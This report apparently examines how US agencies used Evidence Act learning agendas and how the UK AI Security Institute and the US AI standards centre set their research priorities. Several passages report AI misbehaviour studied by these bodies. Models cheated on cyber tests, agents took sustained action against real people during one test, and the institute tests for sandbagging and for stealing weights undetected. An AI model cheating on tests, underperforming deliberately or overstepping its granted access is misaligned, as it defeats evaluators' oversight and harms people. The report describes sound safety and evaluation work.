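None of these studies compares agencies that have learning agendas with similar agencies that don't. That comparison would be difficult because the Evidence Act applied to all 24 large agencies at once, and the one that apparently published no agenda, the Department of Defense, is too unusual to represent the rest. Researchers could look at small agencies and bureaus, which were free to choose whether to have an agenda. But the ones that volunteered probably had stronger evaluation offices to begin with,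 and might have made better use of evidence even without an agenda.

Newcomer and colleagues recognised this uncertainty in 2022. Their diagram of how an agenda is supposed to work has a question mark at the step where an agency's ability to do and use evaluations improves its results. Hofman-Graham and colleagues had already asked evaluators to test whether learning agendas are an evidence-based practice. An AI safety institute that adopted a learning agenda now would be relying on a plausible theory and the accounts of officials who liked the process.

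Even without a comparison group, researchers can check whether an agency answered individual questions from its agenda and what it did next. Learning agendas don't include answers to their questions, according to the *FAQs and Definitions* on Evaluation.gov, the government's website for these documents. Researchers therefore have to search the agency's later studies and decisions.

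## Did agencies answer the questions they had listed?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, each made a change after studying a question from their first learning agendas. They also declared questions finished after completing studies that hadn't really answered them. Both agencies published progress reports, so outsiders can follow their questions until late 2023 or early 2024. Questions at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Labor are harder to follow.

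### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Of the four agencies, the NRC does the work most like an AI safety institute's. Its staff use their own computer models to check the safety of designs that companies submit. Unlike most institutes, it can also refuse a licence.

NRC's *Evidence Building Plan Fiscal Year 2022* lists nine priority questions. The NRC promised "time dependent" actions but gave no completion dates for at least the first eight questions. Its progress by September 2023 comes from NRC's *Evidence Building Plan Fiscal Year 2023*:

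| Subject of the question | Status in September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Lessons from the COVID-19 pandemic | Assessment finished, some guidance revised |
| Data for advanced analytical tools | Document index built, search tools on trial |
| Computer codes for advanced reactors | Models built, progress report in preparation |
| Effort and quality in licensing | Evaluation at the planning stage |
| Workforce planning | Evaluation under way |
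| Making the NRC a more modern regulator | Analysis of performance indicators under way |
| Use of university research grants | Evaluation at the planning stage |
| Public engagement | Literature review under way |
| Environmental justice | Review finished, question closed |

The pandemic question was how the NRC could improve licensing and oversight using what it had learned since 2020. Staff planned to analyse licensing and inspection records, work out which temporary methods had been most effective, and compare experiences with other US agencies and foreign nuclear regulators. Working groups then surveyed and interviewed staff, and produced reports between November 2021 and March 2023. The group on nuclear materials and waste recommended returning to on-site inspections in normal times, because remote and hybrid inspections had caused difficulties. In June 2023 the NRC included some of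 these lessons in its revised instructions for inspecting reactors during public health emergencies.

The NRC published an answer to this question and changed its practice, although staff were still considering whether to formally compare its methods with those of other agencies. The learning agenda probably contributed little to either result, because the NRC had issued its first report on pandemic lessons in January 2021, months before the fiscal year in which it published the agenda.

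The question on computer codes is closer to an AI institute's work. The NRC wanted to know how far its codes could support an independent safety analysis of advanced reactors. Staff planned to list the designs they expected, check what the codes could model and identify the gaps. One expected obstacle was that staff might not see a company's design until the company formally applied. An AI institute has a similar problem if a developer shares a model only shortly before release. By 2023 NRC staff had modelled several types of reactor and run demonstration projects, but the agency didn't state which designs its codes could and couldn't handle, which was the original question.

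For the workforce question, evaluators were to compare the NRC's workload and staffing forecasts with what happened. In 2022 the NRC also promised a second evaluation of whether the planning process was worth its cost. A year later, it had replaced this with a cost-benefit analysis that the first evaluation "may" include. A contractor began work in October 2022 and expected to finish by September 2023. The NRC's *Annual Evaluation Plan Fiscal Year 2025* moved the final report to the second quarter of fiscal year 2024, and the licensing evaluation still hadn't begun.

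The NRC closed its question on environmental justice, or how its work affects poor and minority communities, once staff had finished a review and sent recommendations to the commissioners, without waiting for the commissioners to act on them. It could report progress even more easily on how to become "a more modern, risk-informed regulator", a question so broad that almost any administrative improvement would count. Its listed achievements included an app for processing staff agreements to work from home.

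The NRC may have no evidence plan for fiscal year 2027. Two web searches found none, and the text of the agency's evidence-building page, updated in July 2026, doesn't mention one. Without a new plan, people outside the agency can't tell which of the nine questions it still considers open.

### The National Science Foundation

NSF's *Learning Agenda FY 2022–FY 2026* (2022) lists ten priority questions and explains how the agency chose them. A question had to fill a gap in knowledge, have the support of leaders, and be able to inform an upcoming decision. But NSF also treated any question its leaders had made a priority as significant, so leaders could override these criteria.

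The clearest decision concerned EPSCoR, a programme for states and territories that receive little NSF funding. NSF asked how the programme's three strategies (paying for research infrastructure, sharing the cost of grants with other NSF programmes, and outreach) made universities in those places more competitive. NSF's *Annual Evaluation and Evidence Plan FY 2025* (2024) marks this work as completed and cites three reports:

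- GAO found that the participating states and territories received more federal research funding after they joined.
- A study for NSF developed a way to define and measure research competitiveness.
- An advisory subcommittee consulted people involved in the programme and made eight recommendations.

NSF used the subcommittee's findings to design two new types of grant. It also says the reports informed its decision to end an older infrastructure grant after August 2023. Few agencies have so clearly documented the link between a priority question and a spending decision.

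The reports still left much of the question open. Funding might have risen without EPSCoR, and GAO's before-and-after finding can't show which of the three strategies helped. NSF paused further evaluations because it was already acting on what it had. This may have been sensible, since an agency doesn't always need a complete answer to improve a programme. But NSF was replacing one grant with two others without knowing how much the old one had achieved.

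The Convergence Accelerator, which helps research teams turn their ideas into usable products, is a weaker case. NSF had asked what it could learn from the way the programme selects projects, and how the programme's training gives researchers new abilities. The completed study described the participants. Institutions in 27 states applied in 2019, and the number of states had risen to 40 by the end of the third year. The average team grew from 14 people in the first phase of a project to 50 in the second. These figures don't show whether the selection or the training worked. NSF concluded that it needed better measures and designed five surveys to collect them, but it still listed the item as completed.

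NSF also narrowed one of its questions. It had asked how it could help increase the participation of underrepresented groups in science and engineering, an aim on which it was spending more than $1 billion a year. It gave itself until fiscal year 2026 and hadn't settled on methods, but suggested reviewing its earlier evaluations and running new ones with comparison groups. By September 2023 the work consisted of an internal dashboard for senior leaders and a description of applicants and fellows in a few fellowship programmes, and NSF planned nothing further under this item. A dashboard can show who applies for grants and who gets them, but not whether the spending increases participation.

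NSF cancelled its study of how the pandemic had affected different groups' participation in its programmes and moved its limited evaluation resources elsewhere, because other researchers, some with NSF grants, were already studying the pandemic's effects on science. This is a good reason to drop a question, and publishing it lets others judge it. But the document that gives this reason also links the cancelled question to a different study, of NSF's own staff working from home. Anyone who checked only whether each question had a study attached would think NSF was still working on it.

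The study of NSF's partnerships with companies and other funders ran late because OMB took a long time to approve the evaluators' interviews with grant holders and a comparison group. The interviews needed approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which regulates how federal agencies collect information from the public. An American AI institute that wanted to interview developers about how they responded to its tests could face the same delay.

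#### NSF's new questions

NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Evidence Plan* has three questions instead of ten:

- What data and methods can help NSF measure the results of its investments across the agency?
- How can NSF better identify and reduce security risks in research, such as foreign interference?
- How effective have reforms to its grant reviews been at reducing the burden on applicants and making the agency more efficient?

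Grant review, which NSF calls merit review, is the only topic that clearly carries over, but the question about it has changed. In 2022 NSF asked whether the characteristics of applicants and projects were associated with different funding outcomes, while the 2027 question is about paperwork and speed. Early analysis for the 2022 question found that applicants from some racial and ethnic groups won funding less often than white applicants, although differences in experience and education might explain this. NSF planned a fuller study for fiscal years 2024 and 2025.

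NSF's new plan no longer includes the questions on harassment, climate change, the pandemic and underrepresented groups. NSF had matched its 2022 questions to the Biden administration's priorities, which included equity, climate change and pandemic recovery, and it matched the new ones to the Trump administration's priorities. NSF may have answered some of the old questions by then, but the new subjects follow the change of president more closely than the progress of the research.

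The new plan is shorter, and NSF intends to do all of the work in fiscal years 2026 and 2027, whereas the first agenda covered four or five years. Only some of the new plan's questions are more specific. For grant review, NSF names measures that an outsider could check later, including the average time from application to decision and the hours reviewers spend on each proposal. The question about research security is as open-ended as any in the 2022 agenda. For the question about investments, NSF plans to design a way to measure results in the first year and test it in the second, so even a successful project won't show what the investments have achieved.

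An AI question also disappeared between yearly plans. For fiscal year 2026, NSF proposed to evaluate its work on the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data. NSF would ask what early results or breakthroughs the resource had produced in one priority area ("safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" was one option) and use the answer to design a full-scale version. The 2027 plan doesn't mention the evaluation, so the two plans don't show whether NSF finished or abandoned it.

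### The Environmental Protection Agency

One EPA agenda for 2022 to 2026 covered whether recipients of the agency's grants had met their commitments. EPA's *The Evidence Act* lists a report for the first year, one for the second, and one for the third and fourth together, the last produced in October 2024. EPA reported on this question more steadily than NSF did on most of its own. The page doesn't name any decision that the reports influenced.

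Grants are still on the agenda, but the question has become harder. In its draft 2027 plan, the EPA asks how effectively grant programmes protect health and the environment while using taxpayers' money well. A recipient could do everything it promised, such as holding ten training sessions, without making anyone's water cleaner. After four years of reports on commitments, the agency is still working out how to measure results. Fink (2026), a policy analyst at George Washington University, explains that the EPA will use the year to develop and test ways of assessing certain well-funded grant programmes.

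Hart counted 15 priority questions in the EPA's first agenda, whereas Fink describes three priority areas in the new plan. The draft's question about AI in permitting is narrower than its question on grants. Bloomberg Law's *EPA's Evidence Plan Seeks to Review Use of AI in Permitting* (2026) reports that the EPA wants to know how it can better use AI in decisions on environmental permits, and will start by comparing which parts of two permit systems it has already automated. That comparison is small enough to finish in a year.

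EPA (2026) promised to give timelines and expected difficulties for the work in the draft. But the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility complained in its *Comments on Draft Fiscal Year 2027 Evidence Plan* (2026) that readers couldn't assess how the questions and studies would affect the agency's policies. The EPA planned to send its plan to OMB in June 2026, four months after agencies were supposed to have published their final plans.

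A missing report doesn't prove that an agency failed to answer a question, as the EPA's work on drinking water shows. The EPA expected its findings to be most useful to its own staff and planned to decide case by case whether to post summaries online (EPA, 2025). It also expected that the state governments that had helped with the work would have no capacity to continue. If the EPA published nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had answered the question and used the result internally or had lost the states' help and been unable to answer.

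### The Department of Labor

The Department of Labor has published evaluation plans since before the Evidence Act, including one for fiscal year 2017. In April 2026 it released its evidence plan for fiscal year 2027. If the plan kept to OMB's maximum of five questions, the department dropped or merged at least 53 of the 58 in its first agenda.

The department's page on these documents lists plans but no answers, so it doesn't show what happened to the 58 questions. Somebody would have to match them one by one with the department's studies to find out. Labor's long record of planning evaluations is evidence that it takes them seriously, but it doesn't show how many of these questions the department answered.

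### What the answered questions had in common

The NRC and NSF made the most progress, on their questions about the pandemic and EPSCoR respectively. Both could draw on existing reports or on the experience of people close to the programme. The offices involved could also act on the findings themselves, by rewriting inspection instructions or replacing a grant.

Having somebody in charge wasn't enough. The NRC's workforce evaluation had a contractor, a detailed plan and mostly internal data, and it still ran late. NSF's partnership study also had a team, but it needed permission to interview outsiders. The cases don't show whether tying a question to a decision with a set date helps, because the agencies seldom named such a decision in advance. The cases are also too few and too different to support a general rule.

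The agencies' experience suggests which questions an AI safety institute would find easiest to answer. It could probably learn how to run its tests faster, since it has the records and can change its own procedures. Whether developers fix the flaws it reports is a more important question, but the developers hold much of the evidence. An institute that listed this question without first arranging access to that evidence might end up like NSF, which published a description of the participants in its Convergence Accelerator and marked the work as completed.

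## What has the UK AI Security Institute published about its priorities?

The UK AI Security Institute published its only research agenda in May 2025 and does not appear to have revised it since. The agenda describes topics and methods in detail but does not rank the topics or give dates or a budget. The institute has since made progress on several of the agenda's objectives. In November 2026, its directors warned the Prime Minister about AI companies using AI to build more capable AI, a subject the agenda hardly mentions.

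### The 2025 research agenda

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* explains how the institute chooses topics. The institute favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and risks that the most advanced AI makes much worse. It also looks for remedies that a government-backed body is best placed to develop.

These criteria shorten the list of risks but don't rank them. AI-assisted hacking and AI systems that copy themselves both qualify, and the institute gives no rule for dividing its staff between them. The criteria also leave out how much researchers already know about a risk and whether an official has a decision to make about it. The National Science Foundation considered both when it chose its questions in 2022.

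The institute briefs officials in Britain and allied governments, turns its findings into standards and protocols, and tells developers about weaknesses in their models. It expects its research to have an effect through this work.

It studies six areas of risk, and lists "future research objectives" for five of them:

| Risk area | Subject | Example of an objective |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Attacks on computer systems | Compare how well unskilled people complete hacking tasks with AI and with only the internet |
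| Dual-use science | Scientific abilities that people could misuse | None published |
| Criminal misuse | Help with other crimes, such as fraud | Analyse criminals' requests to AI, together with developers and police |
| Autonomous systems | AI that acts harmfully without human oversight | Test whether models deliberately underperform when they detect a test |
| Societal resilience | Effects of widespread AI use on the economy and institutions | Model how risks such as overreliance on AI and unstable markets are developing |
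| Human influence | Persuasion, deception and manipulation | Find out whether AI advice on health, relationships or careers helps or harms users |

The agenda is most informative about methods. To study criminal misuse, the institute worked with other parts of government to write requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement. It reworded these requests to make a larger set and gave them to a range of models. Another model then graded each response as a substantial answer, an unsubstantial answer or a refusal. The institute acknowledges that this test covers only text and single exchanges, and measures only whether a model complies. A model could comply without helping a criminal more than an internet search would, so the institute planned to compare how models and people using a search engine perform on longer tasks.

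The institute divided self-replication into smaller abilities and built 50 tasks to test them. In one task, a model has to steal an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) while doing a legitimate job, without another model detecting the theft. Testing the abilities separately lets the institute track progress before any model can replicate itself.

Two teams work on how the institute measures models. The Science of Evaluations team checks the institute's claims and methods, and it also aims to predict a new model's abilities before anyone tests it. The Capabilities Post-Training team tries to get the best possible performance out of a model, for instance by giving it better tools or further training. Without that work, the institute could underestimate what a determined user might achieve.

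The safeguards team attacks the protections that developers put on their models and looks for better ones. It also aims to find out whether anything can prevent the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. The control team studies how to limit the harm an AI system could do even if it were trying to cause harm.

The alignment team wants to prevent AI systems from attempting harm. It is starting with honesty because it thinks honest systems could help with the rest of the research without secretly sabotaging it. The team is looking for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a system will have a certain property, such as honesty, if its training has converged (roughly, settled into its final result). The team then needs other evidence that real training gets that far.

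One method the team studies is debate, in which AI systems argue over an answer that is too complex for a person to check directly. A dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so convoluted that an honest debater would need an impractically long time to refute it. The team wants to test whether such arguments appear in practice, whether debate improves performance, and whether training reliably reaches a stable outcome. These are the closest the agenda comes to priority questions, because an experiment could answer each with a yes or no.

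### How the agenda compares with an American plan

The first five elements in this table come from section 312, and the last two from OMB's 2025 instructions.

| Element | What the institute's agenda contains |
|---|---|
| Questions | Mostly objectives, with a few answerable questions |
| Data | Some sources, such as surveys and records of AI use, but no full list |
| Methods | Detailed descriptions for most areas |
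| Obstacles | Technical difficulties, but not staffing, money or reliance on companies for access |
| Steps | Planned studies and tools, in no particular order |
| Intended use | General aims and a few specific uses |
| Completion date | None |

Some objectives would need only small changes to meet the American requirements. The planned study of unskilled hackers already has a question and a method, since it would compare people who have AI models with people who have only the internet. It lacks a completion date and an intended use, such as advising a developer to restrict access to a model if beginners did much better with it.

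Other objectives are too open-ended to complete. For example, under criminal misuse, the AI Security Institute plans to "continually evolve our threat models". It is more specific about how its work in this area will be used, and intends to share results with government partners so that they can decide where to direct police resources.

The institute calls the document a "snapshot in time" and describes each list of objectives as only a "sample". An outsider can check whether the institute did the work on a list, but can't tell what share of its plans the list represents or whether unlisted work took priority. The lists also give no dates, so an outsider can't tell whether the work is behind schedule. None of these omissions would violate section 312.

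The agenda is a long catalogue of interesting work partly because the institute wanted to attract collaborators, funders and staff, and to encourage other organisations to work on the same problems. That format suits those aims better than four questions with deadlines, though the four questions would be more useful to a member of parliament who wants to know what the institute put first.

The institute says it cannot publish all its methods and objectives because its work is sensitive, and it gives no details on dual-use science. But it has published findings in that field. In October 2026, it reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, though later retraining might undo it. So it could probably publish a few of its less sensitive questions in the field too.

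The agenda also has no equivalent of an annual evaluation plan. The Science of Evaluations team checks whether the institute's measurements are sound, but no published objective is to find out whether developers fix the flaws the institute reports, or whether officials make better decisions after its briefings. The closest objective is to make defences against cyberattacks practical enough for organisations to adopt.

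### Progress on four objectives

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the National Science Foundation reported on their questions one by one. The UK AI Security Institute's index of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, which runs to late October 2026, includes no such report. *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's then director (Beaumont, 2025), lists ten achievements but doesn't match them to the objectives published in May 2025.

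#### Realistic cyber tests

The institute wanted to build more cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a multi-step attack. In February or March 2026 it published results for seven models on two ranges it had built. It then used multi-step simulations to test new models. By 20 April it had reported a significant improvement by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the simulations from start to finish.

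The institute therefore met this objective, but the scores need careful reading. In July the institute reported finding cheating in all its tests of cyber capability. A model that cheats can complete a task without the skill being tested.

The cyber work also ran into an obstacle that the agenda hadn't listed. During one test, AI agents took sustained action against real people, using internet access that the institute had given them to mirror an attacker's tools. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It resumed most testing around 1 October. Several teams worked on these changes, which probably slowed other projects, but the agenda gives no dates, so outsiders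 can't tell which ones.

#### Studies of persuasion

In December 2025 the institute published its first paper in *Science*, a study of how conversational AI persuades people. Beaumont reports that it had more than 76,000 participants. The study found that how developers trained and prompted a model increased its persuasiveness more than making it larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

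That finding can help a government decide what to monitor. Because training and prompting matter more than model size, a smaller organisation might also be able to build a persuasive system, so monitoring only the few companies with the largest models could miss it.

The study covers only part of what the institute planned in its agenda, which also included persuasion by multimodal systems, those that handle images or sound as well as text. The institute's later posts describe a partnership on voice AI and a test of whether systems admit to being AI, in both text and speech, but no entry in the index describes a study of multimodal persuasion.

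#### Statistics for sparse results

Long tests of AI agents are expensive, so testers may try each task only a few times. If a model succeeds in two of three attempts, its true success rate could still be very low or very high. The institute planned to create statistical tools for this problem and release them for free.

It introduced the first, HiBayES, within about three weeks of the agenda. HiBayES uses hierarchical Bayesian modelling, which lets an analyst estimate a model's success rate on one task partly from its results on similar tasks, and calculate how uncertain the estimate is. For example, two successes in three attempts at a task are weaker evidence of skill if the model failed nearly all the similar tasks. The method can mislead if the tasks are less alike than the analyst assumes.

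In August or September 2026 the institute added optstop, an open-source tool that determines when to end a test. To save computing power, it continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

The institute also made progress on a related objective, learning how the amount of computing power a model can use affects its performance. In mid-2026 it reported that raising an agent's computing limit changes both the agent's measured capability and the apparent speed of AI progress. Two institutes could therefore test the same model and reach different conclusions if they set different limits.

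#### Grants for alignment research

The agenda also included plans to encourage outside research by offering grants and publishing lists of problems. On 19 February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects to receive money from the Alignment Project, its grant programme for alignment research. New partners had brought the total funding to £27 million.

The total would average £450,000 per project if the first 60 received all of it. Other organisations are contributing, so it doesn't show how much the institute itself is spending. The grants show that the institute carried out its plan to fund outside research, but the index had no post on the projects' findings by late October, which isn't surprising eight months after the announcement.

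#### Limits of the comparison

The institute published work or awarded money under all four headings within eleven months of the agenda. Some of this work had begun before the agenda came out, however. The institute must have nearly finished HiBayES by then, and the persuasion study was so large that it was probably under way too. The agenda says further details of the self-replication tests will follow "shortly", but a post introducing a self-replication benchmark comes before the agenda in the index.

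Readers also can't tell from an index of publications which objectives the institute has abandoned. For example, they can't tell whether its work on multimodal persuasion is late, secret or no longer a priority. When the National Science Foundation cancelled its study of the pandemic's effects, by contrast, it told readers and gave a reason.

### What the institute has published since

The index lists only one research agenda. In June 2026 the agenda's page still described the work on societal resilience as new for 2025, and the institute's website still linked to that page at the end of November. The institute has begun to file its posts under headings such as "Model Transparency" and "Red Team", which aren't among the agenda's research areas. If it had reviewed the agenda every year, as OMB told American agencies to do in 2021, readers could see whether its priorities had changed or only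 been renamed.

#### The October guidance

On 12 October 2026, the institute set out the technical practices that it thinks developers of the most advanced AI most urgently need. According to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AI has progressed faster than several of the practices for managing its risks. Some risks now arise while a company is still developing a model, so a test just before release would come too late to catch them. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the guidance as addressing gaps during both the training and testing of models.

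The guidance covers what developers should do, so it doesn't replace the research agenda. But it treats some practices as more urgent than others, which the agenda never does for research topics. The institute wants to develop these practices with companies and others, not make them compulsory, and hopes they will later inform formal technical standards.

The guidance also shows how ministers influence the institute's work. On 22 September the Prime Minister committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for secure and suitably transparent AI development, and less than three weeks later the institute published its guidance as part of that effort. This fits the agenda, in which the institute said that government priorities would inform any additions to its objectives. It also means that the institute's priorities can change quickly without a change to the agenda.

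#### The letter to the Prime Minister

Seven weeks after the guidance, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is dated 29 November, and the government published it the next day. Burnham read two passages from it to a committee of MPs. Byrne, a member of the committee, published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

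In the first passage, the directors wrote that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They said that how far this would go is highly uncertain, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In the second, they said they believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but again called this highly uncertain.

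*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes another passage from the letter, in which the directors found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The report also attributes to the letter the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript Burnham says this himself after reading the first passage. The attribution matters because the directors had just stressed how uncertain they were.

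The institute had already expressed doubts about safety techniques in its 2025 agenda, writing that there were no known reliable methods for preventing sufficiently capable AI systems from circumventing safeguards. None of the agenda's six risk areas directly covers the institute's concern about AI that builds AI, even though it had paid the research group Epoch AI in 2024 to interview researchers about automating AI development. The alignment team came closest, with plans to study which alignment problems people could safely hand over to AI agents.

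Each passage Burnham read could become a priority question. The institute could ask how much faster companies develop models when AI does part of the work, and which methods of oversight stop working as models become more capable. It would need companies' internal records to answer the first question.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the government's response. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement to keep AI under human control. The Budget had added £500 million for testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement doesn't give the institute's share. Burnham told the MPs that his response drew on conversations with AI companies and other leaders as well as the letter.

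The Prime Minister's Office also said that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The objectives in the institute's research agenda still have no public deadlines.

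## How are the research priorities of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation set?

The White House and the Commerce Department set most of the American centre's priorities through the centre's 2025 mandate, the AI Action Plan and the yearly budget request. The centre, now called CAISSI, has published a list of open research questions, but no single document ranks its research or gives dates for finishing it. In 2024 the Commerce Department's evaluation plan proposed a formal evaluation of the centre's predecessor. By early December 2026 the department still hadn't published an evidence plan for fiscal year 2027.

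### The 2025 mandate

NIST launched the US AI Safety Institute in response to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In March 2024 the institute's goal was to advance methods, tools and guidelines for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fiscal Year 2025 Evaluation Plan* (2024). The institute wrote advice for developers, including a draft on managing the risk that people will deliberately misuse a model, listed on NIST's *Guidelines* page (2024).

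The June 2025 mandate put more weight on national security and economic competition. The centre's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six tasks almost unchanged, except that "SI" has replaced "AI". The centre leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, tracks the adoption of foreign systems, and assesses the state of international competition.

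The centre is supposed to focus its security tests on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. That wording favours research on risks that testers can show today, such as a model helping someone write malicious software, over risks that are harder to demonstrate in advance, such as people losing control of a future model. The centre hasn't confined itself to the three listed risks, however. By early December 2026, NIST had announced practices from the centre for handling incidents that occur while developers are training and testing their models.

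### Tasks from the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan recommends more than 90 actions and names NIST in over 25 of them, according to slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its outside advisory committee in March. The slides match many of these actions to work that NIST was already doing:

- **National security tests.** The centre chairs a taskforce that brings together the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and Defense, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.
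- **Chinese models.** The plan calls for research on whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points, and the centre has published reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek.
- **The science of measurement.** The centre studies how AI agents cheat on tests and how attackers can hijack them.
- **Guidelines.** The centre has drafted advice on testing, partly to help other federal agencies run their own tests.

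For the hijacking research, the centre built a copy of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It then built a system that searches for successful attacks and improves them, and measured how much effort each model took to exploit. Fixed tests often make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker would keep adapting.

These actions specify what the centre should produce, but often not what the government needs to find out. For example, an order to test Chinese models for censorship sets a task, but not a priority question such as whether the censorship affects the Americans who use those models.

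The slides also list five focus areas for the centre, without ranking them. Two are about spreading American AI, at home and abroad. The other three are about tracking competition with China, supporting the secure use of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries.

The centre's research priorities also depend on its access to companies' models. Its agreements with leading developers let it test models before and after release, and waive the terms of service so that its staff can try to break the safeguards. The agreements are voluntary, so a company that disliked a line of research could make that research much harder.

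### The budget request

The budget request comes closest to a ranking because it attaches money to particular kinds of work. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* asks for $16 million on top of the centre's existing $11 million. (In June, Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, gave the new total as $28 million, not $27 million.) The increase has two parts:

- $11 million for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, to identify their capabilities, vulnerabilities and security threats;
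- $5 million for research and for publishing evaluations of the most advanced models, with the aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

The requested increase would pay for 34 new posts, including ten scientists for AI research and testing and two offensive cyber specialists. It was the only programme increase in NIST's request. NIST proposed cutting its quantum research by 32 per cent and its biotechnology research by 35 per cent.

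NIST's only performance measure for the funding increase is the number of testing reports on advanced models that the centre publishes. The centre would publish eight in 2027, ten in 2028 and 12 a year from 2029 to 2031, compared with four or five a year without the extra money. The measure counts every report equally, whether or not it leads a developer to fix a dangerous flaw. The target also gives managers a reason to prefer several quick tests to one long study.

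The administration may have made even this target hard to meet. In June 2026 it reportedly directed the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. In November, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

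That description is too broad, because the centre has continued to publish guidance and its page links to an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the order was reported. The restriction may therefore apply mainly to American models. If so, the centre could test every important American model in 2027 and still miss its target, or meet it with reports on Chinese models alone.

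The centre's leadership has also been unstable. One director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and his successor resigned in July. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think the arrangement could bring it more attention and money. The centre has no published research plan, so the White House could redirect its work without having to revise one.

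### The centre's own questions

The centre's fullest statement of what it wants to learn is *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a blog post by Keller, Steed and Bergman with the centre's applied systems team. It contains 21 numbered questions in three groups.

The first group is about whether tests measure what testers think they measure. A model may answer maths problems correctly without being good at mathematical reasoning, for instance if it saw the problems during training. The second group is about interpreting results, including how to report uncertainty and what to compare a model with. A score for an AI diagnostic tool means little unless readers know how well doctors do on the same cases. The third group is about measuring AI in real use.

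Some of these would make good priority questions, such as how well tests before release predict a model's risks and effects afterwards. If they predict poorly, the centre would have reason to move staff from pre-release testing to monitoring. Another good priority question is how to measure the causal effect of safeguards on real-world outcomes. Others, such as what the best practices are for reporting test results, are too general to answer fully.

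Keller and colleagues call their list of questions an "initial selection" and invite comments by email. They don't rank the questions, assign them to anyone or give dates. They also don't connect any question to a particular government decision, although they explain why better measurement would help the companies and consumers who rely on it.

The centre has made progress on at least one of the questions in the blog post, which is how to measure whether AI improves people's ability to do physical tasks such as laboratory biology. It later drafted a guide to measuring this kind of improvement, known as uplift, and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. The centre doesn't report progress question by question, so readers have to link the guide to the question themselves.

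#### Consultation on testing guidance

The centre consults the public more on its guidance than on its research. In January 2026 it released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that a computer can run and score. The draft explains how to choose and run a benchmark, and how to analyse and report the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the centre asked the public how important each practice was, which ones were missing, and when other kinds of test would be more useful. The public had 60 days to comment, and the centre did not plan to publish the comments. It does not appear to have issued a final version of the guidance.

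The centre could ask the same things about its research questions. An earlier request for views on the security of AI agents drew about 400 submissions, so it has an audience willing to respond. If it published the replies, outsiders could see whether companies and independent researchers had different priorities, and whose advice the centre took.

#### No single ranking or timetable

| Source | Priorities | Ranking | Dates |
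|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 mandate | Six tasks | None | None |
| March 2026 slides | Five focus areas, plus tasks from the AI Action Plan | None | A few, for individual projects |
| FY2027 budget request | Two kinds of work | Implied by the money for each | Yearly targets for the number of reports |
| Research blog | 21 questions | None | None |

The March slides show that NIST can set dates for its work. For a project on detecting deepfakes, they give a start date for a working group, a date for consulting forensic experts, and a September 2026 deadline for releasing the first tools and data. The slides also mention a future "roadmap" of the centre's testing projects, to follow discussions with people in healthcare, finance and education. The roadmap could become a research timetable, but NIST gave no date for it. Its purpose is to remove barriers to using AI, so it might leave out the centre's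 security research altogether.

### What the Evidence Act requires of Commerce

The Evidence Act binds the Commerce Department, the centre's parent through NIST, but doesn't require it to include the centre in its evidence plan.

Commerce has included AI in its evaluation plans before. In the plan for fiscal year 2022, it had NIST assess the resources needed to support trustworthy AI. Commerce's learning agenda for 2022 to 2026 doesn't cover the AI Safety Institute's work because it predates the institute. In March 2024, four months after the government announced the institute, Commerce published its evaluation plan for fiscal year 2025, which made the institute the subject of one of its 14 evaluations.

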